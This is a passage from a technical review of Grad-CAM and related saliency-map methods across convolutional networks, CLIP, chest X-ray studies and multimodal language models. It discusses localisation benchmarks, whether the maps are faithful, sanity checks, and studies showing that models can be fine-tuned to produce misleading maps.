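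A map for one concept should also look different from a map for another. Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 that contained exactly two labelled categories, made a visualisation for each category, and asked 43 crowd workers to identify the category shown. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with the pixel-level method alone. Adding the coarse map helped people tell the two objects apart, but they still misread more than a third of the visualisations.

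### Chest X-rays and the move to transformers

Medical images offer a better benchmark because researchers can compare the map with what a specialist would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) made this comparison for seven widely used methods and concluded that heatmaps may not be ready for clinical use, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the human benchmark on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Its maps were also less accurate when the model was less confident, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

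*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compares a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with a convolutional network, DenseNet-121. On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital's CheXpert collection, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outlined finding 38.1% of the time for ViT-B/16 and 57.5% for DenseNet-121. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The uncertainty ranges around these three figures don't overlap.

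The pattern held at all three sites.

| Source of the X-rays | Annotated findings | DenseNet-121 hits (%) | ViT-B/16 hits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center, USA | 191 | 48.7 | 18.8 |
| CheXpert, USA | 827 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam | 1,243 | 32.7 | 22.4 |

The sites are harder to compare because they differ in their mix of findings, and because findings are marked with outlines in CheXpert but with boxes in the other two. Accuracy also depends heavily on the finding. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the peak of DenseNet-121's map fell within the marked area in 96.4% of the NIH cases. The heart is large and close to the middle of a chest X-ray, so a map that always pointed near the centre would probably do well too.

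*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* calls Grad-CAM a weak explainer for the transformer. The weakness may come from the model or from how the researchers adapted Grad-CAM to it. The same uncertainty applies to the Grad-CAM baseline that Chefer and colleagues outperformed in 2021.

The lung scan result is far better than any of these. Across 912 CT images, the maps had a mean IoU of 0.72 with the lesions radiologists had outlined, and the peak fell on the lesion 91% of the time. The radiologists counted only three to five cases where the map missed a lesion or barely highlighted it, and most of those lesions were nodules under 3 mm or low in contrast. One study of a single kind of abnormality is weak evidence about general photographs, but it shows that the maps don't always localise poorly.

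### CLIP

On one of CLIP's convolutional encoders, Chen and colleagues' gScoreCAM located 20.83% of COCO objects, compared with 11.59% for Grad-CAM. *What does CLIP see per token?* (Khan and Lee, 2026) lists gScoreCAM at only 12.73% on ViT-B/32, a drop that the transformer's coarser grid may partly explain. Khan and Lee's own method, TCLIP, scored 19.07% on ViT-B/32, but their table lists it beside Grad-CAM's 11.59% from the convolutional encoder, so those two numbers don't allow a fair comparison of the methods.

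Zhao and colleagues give the most detailed comparison on a transformer. They used CLIP's ViT-B/16 and the ImageNet-S validation set, which has outlines for 12,419 photographs in 919 categories. They made their Grad-CAM maps by tracing the image-text similarity back to the output of the second-to-last block. The table also includes GAME, a 2021 method from Chefer and colleagues that combines gradients with attention across layers. The TCLIP figures are those Khan and Lee report for the same photographs with the smaller-grid encoder.

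| Method | Peak on the object (%) | Share of heat inside | IoU with the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 12.2 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 18.5 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| GAME | 47.1 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| CLIP Surgery | 57.6 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| TCLIP (ViT-B/32) | 77.5 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights | 83.6 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 89.0 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

According to Grad-CAM's two leftmost figures, a pixel picked at random in proportion to its heat would land on the object 32% of the time, but the hottest pixel lands there only 18% of the time. The peaks are therefore worse guides to the object's location than the rest of the heat, as we would expect if a few background patches had extreme values. The high-norm tokens described earlier are an obvious possible cause. Zhao and colleagues don't test this, though they observe that the maps highlight points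 unrelated to the text.

**How Grad-ECLIP differs.** Grad-ECLIP works inside the last attention step. With $g$ again the gradient of the score with respect to the vector that the CLS token receives there, and $v_i$ the value vector of patch $i$, the map is

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\lambda_i\,(g\cdot v_i)\big)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a spatial weight for the patch. If $\lambda_i$ were the actual attention weight, $g \cdot v_i$ times that weight would be the patch's contribution through its value. Zhao and colleagues tried this and found the result equivalent to plotting raw attention, because a few patches take nearly all of it. They replaced the softmax with a looser weight, which rescales the match between the CLS query and each patch's key to run from 0 to 1. That spreads the map over more of the object.

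So the version that locates objects well does not exactly account for the last attention step, and the one that comes closest to doing so locates them very badly. Zhao and colleagues describe localisation tests as a rationalisation of CLIP's prediction, separate from faithfulness, although Grad-ECLIP also did best overall in their tests that delete and restore pixels.

In the row without spatial weights, every $\lambda_i$ is set to 1 and the map is just $\mathrm{ReLU}(g\cdot v_i)$. Ordinary Grad-CAM produces almost exactly the same map when it targets the first normalisation output of the last block, the tensor that MMPretrain recommends. The peak of the map without spatial weights hits the object 83.6% of the time, compared with 18.5% for the Grad-CAM baseline, which uses the same tokens one step earlier, before normalisation. Much of Grad-CAM's poor performance on CLIP could therefore come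 from the choice of tensor.

Another possible cause is that Zhao and colleagues draw their maps by running CLIP's attention with a single head instead of the usual twelve. In their examples, the single-head version highlights only the object, while the multi-head version also highlights some of its surroundings. That may suit a researcher who wants to outline dogs, but it may also remove evidence that CLIP uses the grass to recognise a dog. Until someone runs Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP at the same tensor with the same number of heads, we can't say how much each change contributes.

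CLIP Surgery (2023) starts from a different kind of map, the direct similarity between each patch vector and the text. Zhao and colleagues credit it and an earlier method, ECLIP, with tackling the counter-intuitive problem that background patches often match the text better than the object does. A similarity map for "dog" can therefore highlight everything except the dog. CLIP Surgery corrects this by changing the model's structure when it computes the map.

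After the correction, whether CLIP Surgery or Grad-ECLIP scores higher depends on the metric. CLIP Surgery has the higher IoU (0.35 against 0.29), but its peak misses the object far more often. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to every pixel of the object, which helps its IoU because that score rewards coverage. It also leaves hot spots outside the object, which lower the other two scores.

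TCLIP has the highest IoU in the table. It compares the final vector of each word with the final vector of each patch and averages the results over 25 slightly shifted copies of the image. Khan and Lee describe their 77.5% in the pointing game as the state of the art, but their table for that test omits Grad-ECLIP's 89.0%. More importantly, neither the final patch vectors nor the final vectors of the individual words affect CLIP's score, so TCLIP's maps don't directly explain why CLIP gave an image its score. They do show that those vectors contain a good deal of information about where things are, which is useful for finding objects.

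### Models that fuse text and image

ALBEF's maps are probably the best-known success of Grad-CAM on a vision-language model. The maps from its cross-attention were more accurate than those from the end of its vision encoder.

The success of the cross-attention maps doesn't carry over to the vision encoder, because the text enters at a different place. In cross-attention, the word "dog" has its own query, which produces an attention weight for every patch. The maps for "dog" and "bicycle" therefore start from different grids of attention weights, and the gradient is only needed to weight the heads.

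The vision encoder of a model like ALBEF or CLIP computes the image tokens before the text has any influence, so every concept shares the same grid of activations. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight that applies equally to every patch, and the word can change the map only through these weights. If no combination of channels separates a dog from the grass, no choice of word will. A good cross-attention map shows that the model can match words to the right patches at a later stage, which is possible even when the encoder's Grad-CAM map is poor.

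Grad-ECLIP doesn't transfer directly to ALBEF either, according to Zhao and colleagues, who developed it. It assumes a roughly linear path from the encoder's last attention step to the final image vector, and ALBEF puts further attention layers in between.

### Models that write text

Li and colleagues built Token Activation Map (TAM) to deal with maps that also cover objects mentioned earlier in the caption, such as a map for "fork" that also covered the plate.

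A gradient map for one word can highlight the object named by an earlier word. When the decoder generates "fork", it attends to the words already in the caption as well as to the image. If "plate" is one of those words, its vector contains information from the patches that show the plate, and it makes "fork" more likely. The gradient of the "fork" logit flows back through that vector to those patches. If the model predicted a fork because of the plate, the heat on the plate correctly shows what influenced the prediction, but it is also a reason to doubt that "fork" is grounded.

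Li and colleagues' own raw maps can't leak in this way, because they don't depend on the earlier words of the caption. If the map for "fork" highlights the plate, the plate's patches must already resemble "fork", perhaps because forks and plates often appear together. They also found only a modest link between related words and similar maps. The correlation between relatedness and the distance between maps was −0.16 for random pairs of words and −0.36 for the most closely related pairs. This correlation doesn't show that the earlier word caused the overlap.

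**The subtraction.** TAM estimates how much of a word's map it could predict from the words before it. Let $A_i$ be the raw map for the current word and $A_k$ the map for an earlier word in the prompt or the caption. The interference map is a weighted average of the earlier maps:

$$E_i = \frac{\sum_{k<i} r_{ik}A_k}{\sum_{k<i} r_{ik}}$$

The weight $r_{ik}$ measures how strongly the decoder's vector for the earlier word points towards the current one, so "plate" counts for more than "a". It is zero if the two words are identical. TAM then finds the multiple of the interference map that comes closest to the raw map, by least squares, and subtracts it:

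$$s = \frac{A_i\cdot E_i}{E_i\cdot E_i},\qquad \bar A_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathcal{D}(A_i - sE_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a filter that removes isolated specks. It sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 window and averages them, giving the most weight to those in the middle of the ranking.

For example, three patches might show a fork, a plate and a tablecloth. If the raw map for "fork" is (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) and the only related earlier word is "plate", with the map (0.2, 1.0, 0.1), the least-squares multiple is 0.77/1.05 = 0.73. Subtracting 0.73 times the plate's map leaves (0.65, −0.13, 0.03), and the ReLU sets the negative value to zero. Ignoring the speck filter, almost all the remaining heat is on the fork.

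TAM pushes the maps of related words apart regardless of what the model did. If the decoder inferred the fork from the plate, the subtraction hides that inference. The result also depends on word order, since "fork" loses what it shares with "plate" only because "plate" came first. Two cleanly separated TAM maps are therefore poor evidence that a model keeps two concepts apart.

Li and colleagues compared the maps with human-drawn outlines on 5,000 COCO images, using Otsu's method to set each map's threshold. TAM raised the IoU for object words in all seven models they tested.

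| Model | Raw map, IoU (%) | TAM, IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.17 | 27.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.82 | 29.12 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 15.94 | 21.38 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 18.23 | 21.76 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.59 | 19.98 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 21.23 | 27.37 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.51 | 28.13 |

Qwen2-VL-2B gained less on the other two datasets. Its IoU rose from 22.93% to 26.26% on OpenPSG and from 17.85% to 18.65% on GranDf.

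Most of the improvement on COCO comes from the filter. With Qwen2-VL-2B, subtraction alone raised IoU from 21.23% to 22.41%, the filter alone raised it to 24.82%, and the two together raised it to 27.37%. Replacing the special filter with an ordinary Gaussian blur, while keeping the subtraction, still gave 26.56%. The subtraction helps more with function words such as "the" and "and", whose maps ought to be empty. The part of those maps below the threshold grew from 51.93% to 69.03%.

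Li and colleagues also report the raw maps in the table under the name Grad-CAM, with identical scores. They argue that the two are equivalent at the decoder's output because the gradient there equals the word's output weights. The gradient does equal those weights at the text position where the model chooses the word, but the final patch vectors have no effect on the logit at that step, so averaging their gradients would give a blank map, as it does for CLIP's last block. Their Grad-CAM corresponds to the version with weights from the CLS token, moved to the end of the decoder. SAGE computes maps traced back to the vision encoder, which their scores don't measure.

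Other methods did worse on the same test. With Qwen2-VL-2B, plotting attention gave an IoU of 8.2%, and attention rollout gave 5.74%. The architectural change from CLIP Surgery gave 15.69%, below the raw map, so a correction designed for CLIP doesn't necessarily work for Qwen2-VL.

*Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LaViDa, a model that fills in many masked words at once and refines them over several steps instead of writing from left to right. It took the maps from a middle layer of the model's language backbone. TAM lost its advantage on COCO but kept a small one on GranDf.

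| Method on LaViDa | COCO, IoU (%) | GranDf, IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.93 | 17.82 |
| TAM | 15.21 | 20.39 |
| Diffusion-CAM | 30.10 | 28.41 |

TAM likely struggles because it relies on a fixed order of words to decide what to subtract. Zuo and colleagues add four clean-up steps to a Grad-CAM map, and noise filtering is again the most effective. Alone, it raised IoU on COCO from 20.12% to 25.85%. The filter smooths the map without using any information about the model, so these gains are evidence about how to draw neater regions. The IoU formula also takes the best match over the object classes in an image, so a map could score well by highlighting the wrong object.

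Zuo and colleagues' test of different layers is more useful for choosing where to compute a map. They ran LLaVA-CAM, a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM for models that generate text, at four depths. At layer 10, the map was on average 2.18 times as hot over the objects as over the background. By layer 29 the ratio had fallen to 1.00, so the map no longer distinguished object from background. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to image information passing into the text in the shallower layers, after which the image tokens become largely redundant. The vision encoder comes before these layers, which favours computing maps there, but neither Zuo and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this.

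### Which concepts are easiest to locate

**Large and small objects.** Object size has the most consistent effect on how accurately the maps locate a concept. In both the X-ray and lung studies, small findings are the hardest to locate, and the enlarged heart is close to a best case. The earlier results for "suitcase" and "doorknob" show the same pattern in everyday photographs, though with a different mapping method. Some of the effect comes from the scores and the coarse grid, so a small object with a poor map may still be well grounded.

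Zhao and colleagues tested attribute words on 50 images from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. They compared Grad-ECLIP maps for texts such as "red object" with outlines of the matching objects.

| Kind of word | Cosine similarity with the outlines | Correlation with the outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.67 | 0.042 |
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| Material | 0.58 | 0.015 |
| Size | 0.46 | 0.010 |
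| Location | 0.28 | 0.011 |

Colour does best, followed closely by size, and location does worst. The scores themselves are harder to interpret. A completely uniform map has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with an outline that fills a quarter of the image, so 0.67 is less impressive than it looks. The correlations are close to zero even for colour. The ranking could also partly reflect how much of the image the matching objects cover. For Qwen2-VL-7B, Li and colleagues noticed that number words gave fainter maps than objects did, and suggested that the model may store the number with the object's token.

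Maps for phrases that pair an adjective with a noun can mislead anyone checking a caption. On 60 COCO images, Zhao and colleagues found that the map for a phrase was almost the same as the sum of the maps for its words, with a cosine similarity of 0.975 for matching adjective-noun pairs. When they used the phrase "white horse" on a picture that only had a horse of another colour, the word "white" highlighted nothing and the map for the phrase highlighted that horse. CLIP's score for such false phrases stayed close to its score for the noun alone. The map for a hallucinated "red car" may therefore fall inside the bounding box of a blue car.

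**Relations.** Adding a location word did not improve the match in the CLEVR test, where the map for "left sphere" fit the outline no better than the map for "sphere". Verbs did better in a few examples, where "holding" highlighted a person's hands and "standing" highlighted the legs. Khan and Lee show separate maps for "left" and "right" in their own examples, and they interpret the heat for "with" in "a woman with her dog and cat" as connecting the woman and her pets. Li and colleagues treat strong heat on "with" as an error to remove. Researchers don't agree on where a relation is in an image, so its localisation score depends on which region the researcher chose to outline.

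**Repeated objects.** In one of Zhao and colleagues' pictures, the map for "toy" covered all three toys, and adding a colour to the text singled out the right one. Adding "young" to "horse" strengthened the heat on the foal but left the other horses highlighted.

Captions that mention the same kind of object twice are harder for TAM. If a caption says that one dog is asleep and another is running, both mentions of "dog" start from the same raw map, and TAM never subtracts the map of an identical word. Nothing in the method therefore ties the second "dog" to the second animal, and the two maps may differ only because of the words in between. A localisation test that accepts any dog in the picture would count both maps as correct.

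*Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* applies TAM to 12,878 words and phrases from Qwen2-VL-2B's descriptions of 1,000 paintings. Maps for concrete objects were more concentrated than maps for style or mood. The hottest tenth of the patches held 30.3% of the heat for objects and 25.9% for mood. This difference held between phrases of equal length, but it is small, and even the object maps were spread over much of the canvas. Zuo and colleagues likewise report that maps for words such as "love" and "guilt" scatter over the whole scene.

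The same researchers compared the maps with outlines from SAM 3, a model that segments whatever a text prompt describes. Average IoU was 0.233 for objects and 0.194 for named figures such as the Virgin Mary. These averages exclude the 35% of objects and 46% of figures for which SAM 3 found nothing to outline. The outlines were also sometimes wrong. For "Christ Child" in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*, SAM 3 also outlined the two cherubs at the bottom, while the coarser TAM map concentrated on the correct child.

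Qwen2-VL-2B often went on to name the painter and the title, getting the painter right roughly 82% of the time and the title 28% of the time. Neither the concentration of the map nor its total heat distinguished the correct names from the invented ones.

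## Whether the maps show what the model used

If a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map of its evidence highlights the tracks. That map scores badly against an outline of the train, while a map that wrongly highlighted the train would score well. Draelos and Carin (2020) give this example in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and argue that IoU should never be used to judge whether an explanation is correct. Nobody can outline the region the model used, as they could the train, because finding that region is the purpose of the explanation. Evidence about faithfulness has to come from the mathematics of the map or from experiments that change the model or the image.

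### What averaging the gradients does

In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the gradient of channel 1 was 1 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right, and Grad-CAM's averaging replaced both with 0.1. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient and then adding the channels gives a different map:

$$\text{own gradients: }\begin{pmatrix}4&1.2\\0.4&-1.2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{Grad-CAM: }\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.6\\0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

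If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, the matrix on the left shows exactly what each cell added to it. The top-left cell added the most, but Grad-CAM peaks at the top right. The bottom-right cell lowered the score by 1.2 and still gets positive heat. If the dog is in the top-right cell and the lead on the handlebars is in the top-left, the pointing game counts Grad-CAM's peak as a hit even though the model relied mainly on the lead.

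Grad-CAM multiplies each channel by a single weight, positive or negative, so it scales every location in that channel by the same factor. If later layers use the channel differently in different parts of the image, the map doesn't show the difference.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested an extreme case. They trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet with the bottom nine of the last convolutional layer's 14 rows permanently blocked from the rest of the network. Some information from the lower part of the image still gets through, because each unit in the upper rows covers a wide area. But the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, can't affect the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy.

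They then made test images with two objects of the same class, one in the usable upper part and one in the dead zone below. Grad-CAM highlighted much of the dead zone. With two dogs, for example, a channel that responds to dogs gets a positive weight because of the upper dog, and Grad-CAM applies that weight to the lower dog too. A localisation test would count both dogs as correctly found.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a small network with random weights, where the classifier has no access to the lower half of the last layer. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected heat is positive wherever the image isn't blank, including in the lower half. The proof covers only untrained networks, so the experiment with VGG-16 is better evidence about models in use.

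### HiResCAM and where its guarantee holds

Draelos and Carin propose a method, HiResCAM, that leaves out the averaging:

$$L_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

They prove that this map is exact for a convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. In such a network, the score is

$$y = \sum_{k,i,j} w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + b$$

The gradient at each location is the weight $w^k_{ij}$, so $L_{ij}$ is the sum of the terms that location contributes to the score. The values in the map add up to the score minus the constant $b$. In the 2 × 2 example, they add up to 4.4.

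ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets average each channel over the image before the final layer, as CAM requires. In these networks, HiResCAM, CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map after normalisation, so Grad-CAM shares HiResCAM's guarantee. Neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has the guarantee in VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers. The guarantee also applies only to locations in the last convolutional layer, and each value there depends on an area of the image wider than its own location.

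To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin removed the averaging step from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and tested them on PASCAL VOC 2012. HiResCAM is exact for these networks, so any difference between the maps is an error in Grad-CAM. Yet Grad-CAM matched the human-drawn outlines slightly better, with an average IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet, using the best threshold for each method and class.

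Crowd workers compared the two ResNet maps side by side for 250 image-label pairs. For most classes, they chose Grad-CAM's map more often than HiResCAM's as the one more focused on the named object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's 80% of the time and HiResCAM's 13%. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM spreads the heat beyond the places the network used, so it covers more of the object. In this experiment, Grad-CAM's map was less faithful than HiResCAM's but did better on both the usual localisation score and human judgement.

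**Models with a decoder.** The proof requires a score that is a weighted sum of the activations. LLaVA's score isn't one, because its decoder repeatedly multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the patch tokens. The contributions therefore may not add up to the score. For example, if $y = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the gradient is 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives two contributions of 6, which add up to 12, although the score is 6.

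**CLIP.** The method fails completely at one commonly used tensor in CLIP, the output of the second-to-last block. A patch token there affects the score only through the layer normalisation at the start of the last block, which removes the token's length. Making the token 1% longer therefore leaves the score unchanged (apart from a tiny constant in the normalisation formula), which means that

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_{i,k}}\,z_{i,k} = 0 \quad\text{for every patch } i$$

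The left side is HiResCAM's value at patch $i$, so HiResCAM's map is blank for every image and every concept. Grad-CAM's map at this tensor has nonzero values only because it multiplies each token by an average that includes other patches' gradients. A patch's own gradient contributes nothing to its value in the map. Zhao and colleagues used this tensor for the Grad-CAM maps whose peaks landed on the object only 18.5% of the time.

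A HiResCAM map made after the normalisation step isn't blank, but its values don't generally add up to the score, because attention isn't linear. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that gave class-specific maps with such a guarantee for every convolutional network and layer.

### Regions that matter but have almost no gradient

In what researchers call saturation, the evidence for a dog is already so strong that slightly more or less of it barely changes the score. The gradient is then close to zero even though the score depends on the dog.

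Suppose the score depends on the evidence $x$ from the dog's patch and the evidence $z$ from a patch of grass:

$$y = 1 - e^{-x} + 0.1z,\qquad x = 6,\quad z = 1$$

Removing the dog would lower the score by 0.998, and removing the grass would lower it by 0.1. But the gradient is 0.0025 for the dog and 0.1 for the grass. If each kind of evidence has its own channel, so that averaging causes no error, Grad-CAM's heat is proportional to the gradient times the activation, which is 0.015 for the dog and 0.1 for the grass. The grass therefore gets almost seven times as much heat as the dog, although removing the grass would lower the score only about a tenth as much.

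Attention weights can saturate in a similar way. An attention weight $a$ changes with its own query-key score at the rate $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Very little gradient therefore passes through the attention weights of a head that attends almost entirely to the dog, which is a reason for particular caution about Shukla and Kira's description of Grad-CAM as causal in this case.

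One remedy is integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from an empty baseline to the actual input, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues explain in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the example, a path from zero gives the dog

$$6\int_0^1 e^{-6t}\,dt = 1 - e^{-6} = 0.998$$

which is the full effect of removing it. The result depends on the choice of baseline, and the method needs many gradient calculations instead of one.

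### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests of whether a map depends on what the model has learned. In the first, they progressively replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised individual layers separately. In the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A useful map should change substantially in both tests.

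Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its maps changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and they became more disconnected in a network trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM failed, as did Guided Backpropagation, its pixel-level component, whose maps still showed the object's edges however many layers were random. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM in the study where crowd workers judged VGG-16 more reliable than AlexNet, so some of the detail in the pictures those workers saw would have looked much the same in an untrained network.

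The result for Grad-CAM depends partly on the similarity measure. Under SSIM, which compares the structure of two images, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Integrated gradients also had mixed results. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks were randomized, although the signs of the values had changed.

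The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the weight-randomisation test as a necessary condition for a method to explain what the model learned. A method that passes can still be wrong. In the 2 × 2 example, Grad-CAM's map depends on the network's weights but peaks in the wrong cell. The heat Grad-CAM places in VGG-16's dead zone is a larger example of the same problem. A map that added up all the encoder's channels would also change if the encoder's weights were randomised, yet it would be identical for "dog" and "bicycle".

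Failing a sanity check may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks the researchers built from pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Adebayo and colleagues tested convolutional and simple fully connected networks, so their result doesn't show whether a Grad-CAM map from a given tensor in a vision transformer would pass.

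### Changing the maps but not the predictions

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned image classifiers to produce misleading maps while still classifying ImageNet photographs correctly. In one version, they trained a ResNet-50 to produce Grad-CAM maps that highlighted the border of the image, whatever the image showed. By their criterion, this worked for 97.3% of 10,000 validation images that the network hadn't trained on. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2%.

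Heo and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 to move heat on its map away from the originally hottest pixels, then tested whether the network had started to use different regions. When they disturbed parts of each image in the order given by the original network's map, the scores of the original and altered networks fell almost identically. When they used the order given by the altered network's map, that network's score fell more slowly than with a random order. The altered network apparently still relied on the old regions, although its new map highlighted others.

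They also tried to swap the maps for two objects in the same picture, an elephant and a fire engine. This worked on most test images with ResNet-50 but almost never with DenseNet-121, so some changes are harder to produce than others.

Fine-tuning a model to move heat into human-drawn boxes, as in ALBEF-AMC, is similar but has a better purpose. The DenseNet-121 result shows that such training can move the heat without changing the evidence the model relies on, so better maps afterward are weak evidence of better grounding.

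Two models can give the same scores for every possible image and still produce different Grad-CAM maps. Viering, Wang and colleagues showed this in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) by adding a channel to VGG-16 that always contained a picture of a smiley face. They gave the channel very large weights in the next layer and then subtracted its constant effect, so in exact arithmetic the scores are unchanged for every image. But the channel's activations and gradients are so large that every Grad-CAM map shows the smiley. Measured accuracy went from 71.592% to 71.594%, a difference due to rounding. Viering and colleagues don't conclude that Grad-CAM is broken for normally trained models.

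### Deleting and restoring parts of the image

The deletion test removes an image's pixels in the order given by the map, hottest first, and the insertion test restores them in the same order. Both tests measure the area under the curve of the model's score as the pixels change, so a lower number is better for deletion and a higher one for insertion.

Xing and colleagues ran both tests on three text-generating models: LLaVA-1.5; LLaVA-OneVision, which processes the image at several resolutions; and Cambrian, which combines several vision encoders. They rescaled the scores relative to those for the original and blurred images. The table compares Grad-CAM with the maps they found by optimisation.

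| Model | Benchmark | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, optimised | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMVP | 0.679 | 0.366 | 0.441 | 0.811 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMStar | 0.689 | 0.292 | 0.372 | 0.953 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CV-Bench | 0.651 | 0.402 | 0.587 | 0.965 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Bench | 0.685 | 0.358 | 0.379 | 0.864 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | MMVP | 0.341 | 0.305 | 0.501 | 0.778 |
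| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | MMStar | 0.406 | 0.317 | 0.550 | 0.870 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | CV-Bench | 0.443 | 0.295 | 0.562 | 0.924 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | LLaVA-Bench | 0.334 | 0.301 | 0.549 | 0.803 |
| Cambrian-8B | MMVP | 0.416 | 0.375 | 0.513 | 0.657 |
| Cambrian-8B | MMStar | 0.391 | 0.334 | 0.656 | 0.860 |
| Cambrian-8B | CV-Bench | 0.471 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.849 |
| Cambrian-8B | LLaVA-Bench | 0.452 | 0.372 | 0.582 | 0.786 |

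The optimised maps have an advantage because the search directly minimises the model's score after deletion and maximises it after insertion, but they show that much better pixel orderings exist.

With LLaVA-1.5, Grad-CAM's maps would have scored higher on insertion on all four benchmarks if their pixel order had been reversed, assuming the insertion and deletion tests use the same blurred image. Under that assumption, deleting the hottest 30% of the pixels leaves the same picture as restoring the coldest 70%, so a map's deletion score equals the insertion score of the reversed map. On MMVP, restoring the hottest pixels first scored 0.441, and restoring the coldest first would have scored 0.679. With the other two models, Grad-CAM's order was better than its reverse.

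This result may not apply to every Grad-CAM map of LLaVA-1.5. Xing and colleagues don't name the layer or tensor they used, and a few high-norm tokens in the background could also distort the order. GAME, a method from Chefer and colleagues, located objects much better than Grad-CAM in CLIP but did even worse than Grad-CAM on both tests with LLaVA-1.5, so good localisation in one model doesn't guarantee faithfulness in another.

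Xing and colleagues also compared maps from their method with records of where people looked when answering questions about pictures. For LLaVA-1.5, the soft IoU was 0.010 and the rank correlation was −0.201. The low IoU could partly come from the method's tendency to highlight small regions. But the negative correlation suggests that maps that score well on deletion and insertion can look quite unlike maps of human attention.

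Before running the tests, Xing and colleagues removed questions that the models could answer with little help from the image. For 25.3% of the MMVP questions, blurring the whole image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30%. The filter left 35% of the MMVP questions, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench. The scores therefore apply to maps for answers that clearly depend on the image.

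Like the black patches on the surgical frames, an altered region may lower the score simply because it looks unnatural. Blurring is meant to reduce this problem, but it leaves some colour and layout visible. The choice of replacement noticeably affected Xing and colleagues' results. With the optimised method on MMVP, the insertion score was 0.811 with a blurred image, 0.696 with random noise and 0.644 with a blank image.

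Deletion can also miss evidence that the image contains twice. Suppose the picture has two dogs, with evidence $x_1 = x_2 = 6$, and the score is $1 - e^{-(x_1 + x_2)}$. Removing one dog lowers the score by only 0.0025, because the other keeps it near 1. Testing each dog separately would suggest that neither matters.

One objection to altering the image is that the model then produces a different text. Xing and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original answer fixed and measuring how probable its words still are, so each word is scored after the same preceding words. Scoring the whole answer at once also reduces the amount of computation, which Li and colleagues consider unacceptably high for this test.

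One limitation of fixing the text is that the test measures the probability of words the model might no longer write. A repeated "dog" may also stay probable after the dog is removed from the image, because the model can copy the word from earlier in the text. The test is therefore most informative at the first mention of a named concept.

### Causal tracing of vision-encoder tokens

Causal tracing changes the values inside the encoder directly. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, an August 2026 study, began with CLIP and short descriptions such as "the lady with the blue shirt". For each image and description, they ran the model three times:

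1. They recorded the similarity score for the original image, $s_{\text{original}}$.
2. They added noise to the image and recorded the lower score, $s_{\text{noisy}}$.
3. They ran the noisy image again but replaced one token at one layer with its value from the original run, which gave $s_{\text{restored}}$.

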